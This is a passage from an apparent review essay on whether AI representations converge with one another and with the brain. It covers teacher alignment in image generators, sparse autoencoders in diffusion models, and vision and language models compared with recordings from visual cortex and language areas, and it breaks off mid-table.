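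But a teacher may help by supplying what the student lacks, as Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (2026), so a helpful teacher doesn't necessarily have something in common with the student. Most of a deep DINOv2 layer is predictable from the layers below it, so they isolated what each layer adds by subtracting the part that a linear map could best predict from the previous layer. They then measured how much of this addition a linear map could recover from a generator trained without a teacher. After 400,000 training steps, the map recovered about 20% of the variance for layer 3 but less than 5% for layers 9 and 12.

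This helps explain how a generator can grow more similar to DINOv2 while still lacking its deepest content. 18% of layer 12 as a whole could be recovered from the same generator, because that layer still carries much of what the earlier layers computed. The pattern held for three sizes of generator and a second set of photographs, though it was flatter when the teacher was a masked autoencoder.

Wang and colleagues also ran 14 short training runs, each of which aligned one teacher target with one block of the generator. The benefit of alignment had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the share of the target that the generator lacked. Its correlation with CKA, a measure of similarity, was −0.85, so alignment tended to help less where the two networks were already more similar. The speedup from REPA is therefore poor evidence of convergence. An aligned generator's resemblance to DINOv2 doesn't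 count as convergence either, because the generator was trained to match DINOv2.

The imposed match is also incomplete. Xu and colleagues describe a follow-up called SARA, which found that the 50 largest directions carried 82.6% of the total in REPA's representations and 63.9% in DINOv2's. The individual patches matched, but the overall geometry differed. Another follow-up, HASTE, found that alignment helped early in training but could later erase detail the generator was learning. Generators need fine visual detail that recognition networks can discard. HASTE therefore switches the alignment off partway through training.

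### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion models

Single units in diffusion models had proved hard to match, so researchers turned to SAEs, which had already worked on language models. They had to adapt the data but made little change to the equations. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, treating each position in the picture much like a word fragment. They used separate SAEs for three blocks and for the beginning, middle and end of denoising.

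Researchers often label a language model's features by having another model summarize the texts that activate them most. Tinaz and colleagues also needed a different labeling method for the image generator, so they used object detectors to find what the finished pictures contained at the positions where each feature was active. Before the first denoising step was complete, when the generator's estimate of the final picture still showed nothing recognizable, they could use these labels to predict roughly where each object would end up.

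What steering could change depended on when they did it:

- At the beginning, it changed the layout. Given the prompt "An apple in a basket", increasing the apple features in the bottom-right quarter and reducing them elsewhere put the apples there.
- In the middle, the layout no longer moved, but the style could still change.
- At the end, only small details of texture changed.

Steering an image generator requires choosing when to apply a direction as well as how strongly. A feature that has no effect late in generation might have a large one early on, so a failed test at one step doesn't show that the feature is unused.

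He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASL* that labeling features by what activates them most is unreliable for pictures in general. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so a feature that fires on smiling faces could stand for any of these. They trained an SAE as usual, then used 1,000 photographs per concept to learn which of its features produce the wanted change. They scored each edit by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, the ratio was 4.5, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other editing methods. For a big nose it was only 1.06, so the edit changed other attributes almost as much as the nose. The lead over the next method was also far smaller than the variation between pictures.

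Separate SAEs create the same matching problem within one generator as they do between language models. Lei and Yao (2026) therefore trained one dictionary of 10,240 features on four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. This is the other SharedSAE, unrelated to Ognev and colleagues' method. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

z = TopK(E(A_b(x/σ_b)) + φ(b, t))

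Here x is what block b adds to the activations at step t, σ_b puts the blocks on one scale, A_b is a small correction for each block, and φ adjusts for the step. The encoder E and the dictionary stay the same across blocks and steps. The dictionary explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 51% for four separate SAEs. But the separate SAEs came from a single-step version of SDXL, so the two figures are for different activations.

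Lei and Yao found that during denoising, activity related to a concept moves from the earliest of the four blocks toward the middle and later ones, and different features take over. They describe the representation of style as distributed, which fits with style being a property of the whole picture. They could still remove both styles and objects by suppressing ten selected features per block. On 142 prompts prone to produce nudity, suppressing the relevant features cut the number of pictures that a detector flagged from 59 to 1.

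The selected features depended on the starting noise, though. Between seeds, about seven of the ten features selected for a concept stayed the same, compared with eight or nine for the separate SAEs. Successful removal shows that the selected features matter for the concept, but another set might have worked as well.

### Comparisons with language models

Few studies directly compare image generators with text-only language models. The large studies of agreement between text and images use vision encoders, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that even these encoders agree with language models much less than with each other. Generators partly resemble encoders and encoders partly resemble language models, which doesn't imply that generators resemble language models. If A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and B and C do too, A and C can still be uncorrelated.

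One reason for doubt is that generators trained without a teacher may lack the part of an encoder that best matches language. DINOv3 agreed with language models mainly in its later layers, and these generators mostly fail to develop what the deepest layers of DINOv2 hold. This inference is tentative because the two findings involve different encoders and different measurements.

A direct test would also have to account for the prompt's influence. A text-to-image generator receives its prompt through a text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP. If the generator's activations for "apple" resembled a language model's, the resemblance could come from that encoder. Researchers could instead run the generator on existing photographs with an empty prompt and compare its activations with a language model's activations for captions of the same photographs.

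The success of SAEs in both kinds of model doesn't fill this gap, because only the method for finding features has transferred. Researchers trained a new dictionary for each generator. Until someone compares their responses and effects, a feature labeled "apple" in a generator and one in a language model are known to share only a label. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* came closer to transferring a feature by moving a word's vector from a text-only model into one that accepts images. The corresponding test for a generator would be to move the language model's direction for "apple" into a chosen block and step, with a prompt that doesn't mention apples, and see whether an apple appears.

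## Vision models and the visual cortex

A brain and a vision model can receive the same photograph, so researchers can compare them without relying on captions. Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognize objects. The first area, V1, responds to simple patterns such as edges at a particular angle. V2 and V4 respond to more complex patterns, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end of the series, responds to objects and their parts.

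### Predicting neurons from a network

Most comparisons between vision models and brains use linear predictivity. For each brain area, researchers choose the layer of the network that fits it best, fit a linear map from that layer to the recorded responses, test the map on new images, and divide the score by the noise ceiling. To keep the map from fitting noise, they usually minimize

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

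where X holds the network's activations, Y the brain's responses and W the weights of the map. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how much. Choosing the best layer can also inflate the score. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, avoid this by choosing both the layer and λ without looking at the final test images.

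The method became standard after Yamins and colleagues (2014) used it in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They found that a network trained only to classify objects predicted IT better than a network trained directly to predict the neurons. This suggested that the need to recognize objects had shaped this part of the brain, as Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. The inference became less clear when networks trained without any labels also predicted IT well.

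The Brain-Score benchmark turned the method into a public contest. Anyone can submit a model, and the site tests it on private data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behavior. Researchers can therefore check whether advances in computer vision also produce better models of the brain.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out, though, that the test images usually come from the same domain as the images used to fit the map. A map that scores well on photographs of objects might therefore fail on line drawings of them.

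### The dimensions that networks share with the brain

A single score for a whole network doesn't show which parts of it resemble the brain, so Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, split networks' activations into separate dimensions. They found that the dimensions common to many networks were also the most brain-like. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault summarizes the result as showing that brains share a small number of universal dimensions with networks of different architectures and starting weights.

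In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects to find out what such dimensions represent. For each model, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was in the layer just before the output. They then approximated this table of similarities as WWᵀ, where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension. One column might have high values for animals and values near zero for everything else.

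The columns refer to the same photographs in every model, so the researchers could pair each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity with its partners, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave a score of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of what was possible.

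People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what they had in common. They could not identify a pattern for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions represented a concept such as food or animals, either alone or together with a visual property. The interpretable dimensions found in few models more often represented color or texture. Universal dimensions were more interpretable at three earlier depths as well as in the layer before the output, where categories would be expected.

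Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex and human similarity judgments. However, size, performance, architecture, training objective and training data did not explain which models had these dimensions. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which implies that larger and more capable models should have more.

### What brings a network closer to the brain

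Ready-made models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one matches the brain better than another. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, trained their own versions of DINOv3, with 21 million to 7 billion parameters. Three versions had the same design and 10 million training images each, but one learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite pictures and one from microscope images of cells.

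The researchers compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four others. MEG measures magnetic fields outside the head and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. The match improved with larger models, longer training and the use of ordinary photographs as training data. Later layers also best predicted later brain responses, with a correlation of 0.96 between a layer's depth and the time of its best match. The depth of the layer that best matched a brain area correlated more weakly, at 0.38, with the area's distance from V1.

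The match with sensory areas appeared early in training, while the match with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, took much longer. Averaged over the analyzed brain locations, the correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterward. At the best location it reached 0.45. These are raw correlations, so they are not comparable with scores divided by a noise ceiling.

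The people in the scanner were looking at ordinary photographs, which may partly explain the advantage of networks trained on such photographs. A network trained only on pictures of cells will probably represent a dog badly, however well it represents cells. The advantage therefore seems to give only limited support to Ramidi and Scharp's view that networks converge on human experience of the world. A fairer test would also include brain responses to satellite or microscope images, ideally from people who work with them.

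Another 2026 study, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 existing language and vision models with fMRI recordings of people looking at natural scenes. Models that performed better tended to match the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Performance therefore accounts for about 28% of the variation in brain match among the vision models. The match appeared early in training, and a model's past match predicted its later performance more reliably than its past performance predicted its later match. This is consistent with brain-like representations helping models learn, but something else that improves early in training could produce both the match and the performance.

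### Captions as a model of visual cortex

In *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's vectors for captions can predict how high-level visual areas respond when people look at the corresponding pictures. The people saw no captions, so these areas seem to organize scenes partly by the kind of information that a caption contains.

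The match may not extend to the whole visual system. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models*, used RSA to compare vision and language models with fMRI recordings from the same collection of natural scenes. Language models given captions matched the lateral occipitotemporal cortex better than vision models did. Researchers link this region, on the side of the brain, to motion and social perception. But the language models' scores were negative in early visual cortex and in ventral areas that respond to scene layout.

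Even the match in the lateral region may depend more on individual words than on how they are combined into sentences. The final score was almost proportional to the score at the language model's first layer, where it has barely begun to combine words. A caption that mentions a man, a dog and a ball might therefore match the brain's response nearly as well with its words in a different order, although the study did not test this directly.

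Vision models matched a much larger part of the brain. Their scores for each brain area correlated strongly with how similar that area's representations were between people (R² = 0.94). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla interpret this as evidence that people and models converge on a common way to represent scenes. But data quality could explain part of this correlation, because noisy recordings lower both the agreement between people and the agreement with models.

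### The fit stops improving

For several years, the best vision models were roughly also the best models of the brain, as we would expect if capable networks and brains are converging. Linsley and colleagues found that models on Brain-Score predicted the responses of neurons in IT better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, rose to about 70%. Models at that level explained about half the variance in the responses, and more accurate models explained less.

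The researchers found the same reversal in a second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. They tested hundreds of models from a public library, 111 of which classified images about as accurately as people did. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data helped explain how well the less accurate models predicted IT, but no design choice helped explain it among the more accurate ones.

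Linsley and colleagues suspect that accurate models rely on different parts of the image than people do. They had people mark the parts of a photograph that mattered for recognizing the object in an online game, then compared those parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Here too, agreement rose and then fell as accuracy increased. Training networks to use the parts that people marked made them better at predicting IT. This suggests that relying on different parts of the image contributes to the poor fit, though the extra training may have changed the networks in other ways.

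Public models come from many developers with different training methods, which could have affected the trend. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They fitted the following curves to the average score for V1, V2, V4 and IT, and to how well the networks reproduced the mistakes that primates make when recognizing objects:

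- Neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)
- Behavior: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

S is the score as a share of its maximum, and C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations. The match with neurons levels off at 0.48. The match with behavior keeps rising toward 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so a perfect score is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

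Gokce and Schrimpf's 0.48 and the "half the variance" that Linsley and colleagues report are different measures. Gokce and Schrimpf describe theirs as a correlation divided by its maximum and averaged over four areas, while Linsley and colleagues' figure is a share of variance in IT alone.

Training partly on brain recordings can further improve a vision model's match to the brain. Gokce and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify images and predict brain responses at the same time. In five of six datasets, more recordings gave a better match, with no sign of leveling off, and the gains carried over to other datasets. The exception was a noisy set of scalp recordings. Ordinary architectures can therefore get closer to the brain than they do by default. But this is not evidence of convergence, because the model was trained to match the brain, just as some generators are trained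 to match DINOv2.

### Why studies disagree about the trend

Studies that use fMRI often report that better models match the brain better, while studies that use electrodes report a plateau or a decline.

| Study | Brain recordings | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Electrodes in monkey IT | Match rises with accuracy, then falls |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Electrodes in four monkey visual areas | Match rises with computation, then levels off |
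| *Alignment between Brains and AI* | fMRI | Match rises with performance |
| Raugel and colleagues | fMRI and MEG | Match rises with size and training |
| Gokce and colleagues | Electrodes, fMRI, MEG and EEG | Match levels off with all four |

One plausible reason is that fMRI measures coarser structure. If most neurons in one cube of tissue respond to animals but each prefers a different kind, the average keeps the response to animals and loses much of the detail. A model could therefore match the fMRI signal well even if its finer features differ from the neurons'. Since models seem to agree most on broad categories, fMRI may also miss a decline that electrodes would detect.

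However, the type of recording can't be the whole explanation. Gokce and colleagues used one procedure on eight datasets and found that the match leveled off in all of them, including both fMRI datasets. Public models that they had not used to fit the curves followed the same pattern. Architectures that scored very differently after little training also ended up with similar scores.

A high correlation between accuracy and brain score across 630 models is compatible with a plateau among the best of them. Suppose six models have accuracies of 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and their brain scores are 0.30, 0.38, 0.44, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.48. The correlation is 0.91, even though the most accurate model matches the brain less well than the second most accurate. The strong early gains that Raugel and colleagues found during training are also compatible with a plateau.

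The amount of brain data also affects the scores. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the map on more recordings improved the match more than any other change they studied, and each doubling of the data brought a roughly equal gain. Their eight datasets range from 135 images to 70,000, so the same model could get quite different scores in two experiments even if the two brains represented the images in the same way.

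Together, these studies support a rise followed by a plateau better than continued convergence. The evidence for a decline is narrower, because it comes mainly from monkey IT and from public models with mixed training histories. The match between networks and brains may also depend on what the monkeys are doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys that either passively viewed images or had to identify the objects in them. The researchers expected the networks to match the brain better during the task, but the match was worse.

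### Predicting the network from the brain

All of these scores measure how well a network predicts the brain, so they don't detect anything a network encodes that the brain doesn't. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested for this in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) by using recordings from monkey IT to predict the activations of individual units in vision models.

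Vision models predicted about half the variance in monkey neurons' responses, but the neurons predicted the models' units much less well. The study used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, along with 300 drawings and other stylized pictures, according to InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026). The researchers did not find this asymmetry when they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's.

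The missing information could be in neurons that nobody recorded, but the comparison between monkeys makes this less likely. If a small sample of one monkey's IT neurons predicts another monkey's IT neurons well, the sample probably captures much of what IT commonly represents. Samples from both monkeys could still miss the same rare type of neuron, though, and a model's units might include its equivalent.

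Differences between networks provide further evidence, since the same neurons are available to predict each one. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, were easier to predict from the brain than ordinary networks. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features that brains do not use. This would also fit with model metamers, which are images a network treats as equivalent to a photograph but people often can't recognize.

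Model units that can be predicted well from neurons also seem more relevant to behavior. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) found that these units were better at predicting how well people and monkeys distinguish objects than the units that neurons predicted worst. The same was true of monkey neurons that could be predicted well from other monkeys' neurons. These model units are the most promising places for interpretability researchers to look for features that also exist in the brain.

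Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether training could reduce the asymmetry. If you sort the dimensions of a representation from most to least variance, the variance of dimension i often falls roughly as

1/i^α

A larger α means fewer dimensions carry most of the variance. Researchers have measured an α of about 1 in V1 of mice and monkeys. One theory is that a much smaller value would let tiny changes in an image alter the response too much, while a larger one would waste capacity.

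Kostousov and colleagues trained an image network with an extra penalty that pushed α toward a chosen value. In the networks with the highest α, the share of variance that IT could predict rose from 12% to 29%. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of prediction in both directions, rose from about 20% to 31%. This implies that the network's ability to predict the brain fell from around half the variance to around a third, which seems larger than the modest loss the researchers describe.

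The best result also came with α between 1.2 and 1.6, above the value measured in V1. A network that concentrates its variance in fewer dimensions has less for the brain to predict, so it can score higher without gaining brain-like features. The experiment shows that the asymmetry depends partly on how a network distributes its variance, but it doesn't show that the penalty made the network work more like a brain.

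### A small core and many differences

Chen and Bonner's shared dimensions are compatible with the poor reverse predictions. Suppose an area of the brain encodes five features, each with a variance of 100. A network encodes the same five, along with 500 others that each have a variance of 0.2. The network predicts the brain perfectly, and CKA between them is 0.9998. In the other direction, the brain predicts only the five shared features. If every feature has its own unit, that is 5 units out of 505, or 1%.

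Kostousov and colleagues get that 1% by counting every unit equally when they average their scores. If they weighted the average by variance, brain activity would predict 83% of the network's activity. Mineault offers essentially this explanation. Chen and Bonner's method emphasizes dimensions with high variance, so it gives almost no weight to the many small dimensions specific to one model.

Mahner and colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Their method also emphasizes large differences between images, yet it found many dimensions specific to one or a few models. These contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones did. So networks differ partly in their main dimensions, not just in the many small ones.

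Low-variance dimensions matter in the brain too. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that the visual cortex spreads information about natural scenes over a very large number of dimensions, whose variance falls steadily across nearly four orders of magnitude. Aligning different people's brain responses showed that people share these dimensions, including the low-variance ones. A few universal dimensions can therefore account for much of a similarity score while leaving out most of what human brains have in common.

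### Are the differences errors?

How researchers should treat these differences depends on where they come from. The organizers of a debate at CCN (2025), a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, described a "universal representation hypothesis", which holds that humans share the components common to different networks but not those specific to one network. If this is true, they wrote, comparing models to find out what makes them brain-like is futile, because any good network will have the same relevant components.

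Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this view treats too many differences as mistakes. "Umwelt" means the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the color red, and their vision isn't a failed version of human vision. The researchers propose that two systems share representations where their senses, goals and surroundings overlap, and differ elsewhere for equally good reasons. Adrien Doerig, who led the work on captions, is a co-author, so a researcher can evidently find a match between language models and visual cortex without accepting universality.

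Some of the evidence fits this proposal well. Classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape, and this difference is consistent. But differences between species are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than they first appear, because it concerns systems with enough data and capacity. Bosch and colleagues reply that even with a larger brain and more experience, a bee would not develop human representations, because its body and needs would still differ from ours.

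Mineault takes a middle position. He thinks researchers should expect capable networks and brains to converge by default, which makes the places where they diverge the most interesting to study. He also notes that Brain-Score results for vision have stayed similar for a decade, so waiting for better AI is unlikely to produce a model of the brain. In November 2026, he and Bing Wen Brunton debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The answer affects research spending, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in large models trained on brain data.

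Mahner and colleagues' data could help to test the two views of these differences. People could find no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, which seems to support the idea that these dimensions are errors. But the study averages universality over all the other models, so a dimension that ten models share because of similar training would score low, just like one that appears in a single model by accident. If Bosch and colleagues are right, many of the least universal dimensions should recur within groups of models that have similar data or goals, and some should match the brains of animals with similar needs.

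## Language models and the brain's language areas

Language models can predict some activity in the visual cortex from captions, but researchers more often give the model and the person the same text. People read sentences or listen to a story while a scanner or implanted electrodes record from their language network, a set of areas mostly in the left temporal and frontal lobes. As with vision models, researchers fit a linear map from one layer's activations to the recorded responses, then test it on other parts of the text. Before fitting, they combine the activation vectors for all the words covered by each brain measurement, for example by adding up the vectors in a sentence. With fMRI, they also allow for the delay in the blood signal, often by using the words from two to eight seconds before each scan.

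The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is the model's brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used this design.

Much of this work follows *The neural architecture of language*, a 2021 study by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues that compared how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored highest, and on one dataset it explained all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimized to predict the next word. Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

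### How much simpler features explain

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same three datasets and found more mundane explanations for most of these results. They focused on two fMRI experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence.

The earlier study had split the sentences into training and test data at random, so the test data could include the third sentence of a passage while the training data included the second and fourth. An fMRI signal changes slowly, so neighboring scans look alike whatever the person is reading. A language model's vectors for neighboring sentences also tend to be similar. The regression can therefore learn roughly what the signal looked like during each passage without learning anything about language.

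To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about what the text says. It gives each sentence a vector that is similar to the vectors of nearby sentences in the same passage and perpendicular to the vectors of sentences in other passages. With random splits, this model outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. On another of the three datasets, recorded from people listening to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance when the researchers kept each story entirely in either the training or the test data.

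They then kept whole passages together and asked how much of GPT2-XL's success simple features could explain. They computed

share = 1 − [R²(both) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

If GPT2-XL explains 3% of the variance, the simple features explain 2.5%, and both together explain 3.6%, then the simple features account for 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explains. The table shows how this share rose with more features.

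| Features, each row adding to the last | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| One fixed vector per word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Different vectors for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only about 10% and 2% of what GPT2-XL predicted was left after all of these controls. But some features in the table are clearer confounds than others. We learn little about language from a response that depends on sentence length, whereas word meaning may be something the brain and the model really share. However, GloVe, a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also captures word meaning, so most of GPT2-XL's match on these data is not evidence that the brain combines words the way a language model does.

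Sentence length and position also accounted for 98% and 100% of what an untrained GPT2-XL predicted. A random network can encode both. Some of its units have a positive average output, so their summed output over a sentence grows with the number of words. It also adds a fixed vector for each position, and these vectors differ even before training. An earlier study, *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022), found that untrained models explain a significant amount of brain activity and that training improves the fit. It attributed most of the untrained models' success to words that occur in both the training and the test data.

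Similar problems affect other kinds of recording. In the third of the 2021 datasets, five people with implanted electrodes read eight-word sentences. A word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT2-XL predicted. Word rate, the number of words a person hears during each scan, is a likely confound for stories. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, cite an analysis in which word rate and fixed word vectors accounted for most of what transformers could explain.

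Context may still contribute to the match despite these results. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Merlin and Toneva in which part of the match in language areas remained after controls for word-level information and for how well the model predicts the next word. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and that complex features might add much more in datasets with many recordings per person. The size of the match that remains after such controls is uncertain, but a raw brain score clearly overstates it.

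### Size, training and middle layers

If capable models and brains are converging, larger and better-trained language models should match the brain more closely. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the 25 studies generally support this. One of them, by Antonello and colleagues, found that each doubling of model size improves the match by about the same amount. Two others also found a better match in larger models.

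Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so the regression has more predictors. When they compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Width also raises the chance level of CKA, so it can create a false trend in two quite different scores.

The evidence on training is also mixed. One study found that GPT-2 reached a nearly maximal match to brain activity after 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, and that billions more words improved its next-word predictions but not its match. Another found that training models to follow instructions improved the match by 6% on average, but a third found no significant benefit among models of the same size. The first two studies, according to Feghhi and colleagues, used the passage recordings with random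 splits, so they may have partly measured the slow drift of the fMRI signal.

The review sorts studies by whether they agree with each hypothesis. It doesn't combine their effect sizes, which would be hard because the studies use different data and measures, so its overall conclusion gives little idea of how strong the trend is. Given Lin and colleagues' result, the case that size itself makes language models more like the brain looks fairly weak.

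The evidence that middle layers match the brain best is more consistent. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2019, in several kinds of language model. The last layers probably match less well because they specialize in choosing the next word. The exact depth of the best match varies, with LLaMA models peaking relatively early and Meta's older OPT models about three quarters of the way through. The result can also depend on how researchers split the data. Feghhi and colleagues found that the middle layers of GPT2-XL scored best when passages were kept together, but worst when sentences were split at random.

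The match also extends across languages. Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026) summarizes a study by de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, who used multilingual models to predict responses in the language network of speakers of 21 languages. These models represent different languages in a shared space. Maps from model representations to brain responses, when fitted on some languages, also worked on others without further training. Such maps can't depend on memorized responses to particular words, though they could still depend on word meaning or sentence length.

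### Sentences on which models agree

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini, Casto and colleagues chose some sentences that different language models represented similarly and others that the models represented differently. They did the same with images and vision models. The models matched the brain better on the stimuli they represented similarly.

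This is stronger evidence than a correlation across models because both conditions use the same models, so a better match can't come from one model being wider, newer or trained on more text. The researchers also measured agreement using only the models, so they did not pick stimuli for their match with the brain.

Suppose each model's activations combine a part shared by all models with a part unique to that model, and the brain encodes only the shared part. If the shared part makes up 80% of the activations' variance for one set of sentences and 30% for another, and a linear map can't separate the two parts, the models can explain at most 80% of the brain's variance on the first set and 30% on the second. If the brain had no special relation to the shared part, there would be no particular reason to expect this difference.

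The two sets of stimuli could still differ in other ways. Saha and colleagues found that vision models agree most on typical, uncluttered pictures. People may also respond more consistently to such pictures, which would make the recordings less noisy and by itself improve the match. Separate noise ceilings for the two sets would help to rule this out.

Agreement between models seems to depend partly on the stimulus. In their later study of single pictures, Hosseini and colleagues measured how much three vision models disagreed about each picture and used this to predict how far a fourth model would deviate from the other three. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, depending on which model they left out. The effect is modest and the study had no brain recordings, but it shows that the disagreement doesn't come only from the quirks of one model.

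### The order of layers and the timing of the brain

Electrode recordings can show both how closely a model's layers match brain activity and when they match it. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, they fitted a separate map from the layer to brain activity at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. They then identified when each layer's predictions were most accurate.

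In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, deeper layers of GPT2-XL matched later activity. The correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best match was 0.85 there, 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. In the temporal pole, the first layer matched best about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. An area close to the auditory cortex showed no such order. These figures are for words the model predicted correctly, but the pattern also appeared for words it failed to predict, and with Llama 2.

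A simpler explanation could be that early layers mostly represent the previous word and late layers the current one, with a gradual blend in between. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the 46 middle layers with artificial ones that mixed the first and last layers in changing proportions. The real layers followed the brain's timing significantly better. Handmade features for sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning predicted the recordings less well than the language models did, and the order of these features did not match the brain's timing.

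The high correlations describe the order of the peaks, not how accurately the model predicts brain activity. Adjacent layers in a transformer tend to be very similar, so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent observations. The temporal pole result comes from only six electrodes. Still, the order held in an analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients. Raugel and colleagues found a similar order when they compared DINOv3 with brain responses to pictures.

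A language model and the brain can process words through a similar sequence of steps without sharing a mechanism. GPT2-XL passes each word through 48 separate layers, while the brain seems to go through a similar sequence over time within a single area. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network, which reuses the same units from one moment to the next, might model the brain's process better. Nastase and colleagues proposed that language models may use the same computational principles as the brain. In reply, Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that such matches between models and the brain can help narrow down hypotheses about the brain's mechanism but can't identify it.

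### Who did what to whom

In ordinary text, sentences with different meanings usually contain different words, so a model can match the brain fairly well while ignoring how the words fit together. Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences to separate a sentence's meaning from the words it contains. The sentences form six groups of 18, and those within a group share most of their words. For example, one group includes "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

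Thirty people read each sentence four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare the brain's responses with four ways of representing a sentence:

- The average of fixed word vectors, which is the same for two sentences that contain the same words in a different order.
- Activations from transformers. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, lists the five models as ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings.
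- A graph that links the concepts in the sentence by their relations.
- A hybrid with a separate word vector for each role, such as the person acting, the person or thing acted on, and the place.

Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, transformers matched the language network no better than averaged word vectors did. Most of these pairs share few words, so vocabulary is enough to tell the sentences apart. The results differed greatly for the 918 pairs within groups.

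| Representation | Correlation with the language network, pairs within groups |
|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 |
| Transformers | −0.045 |
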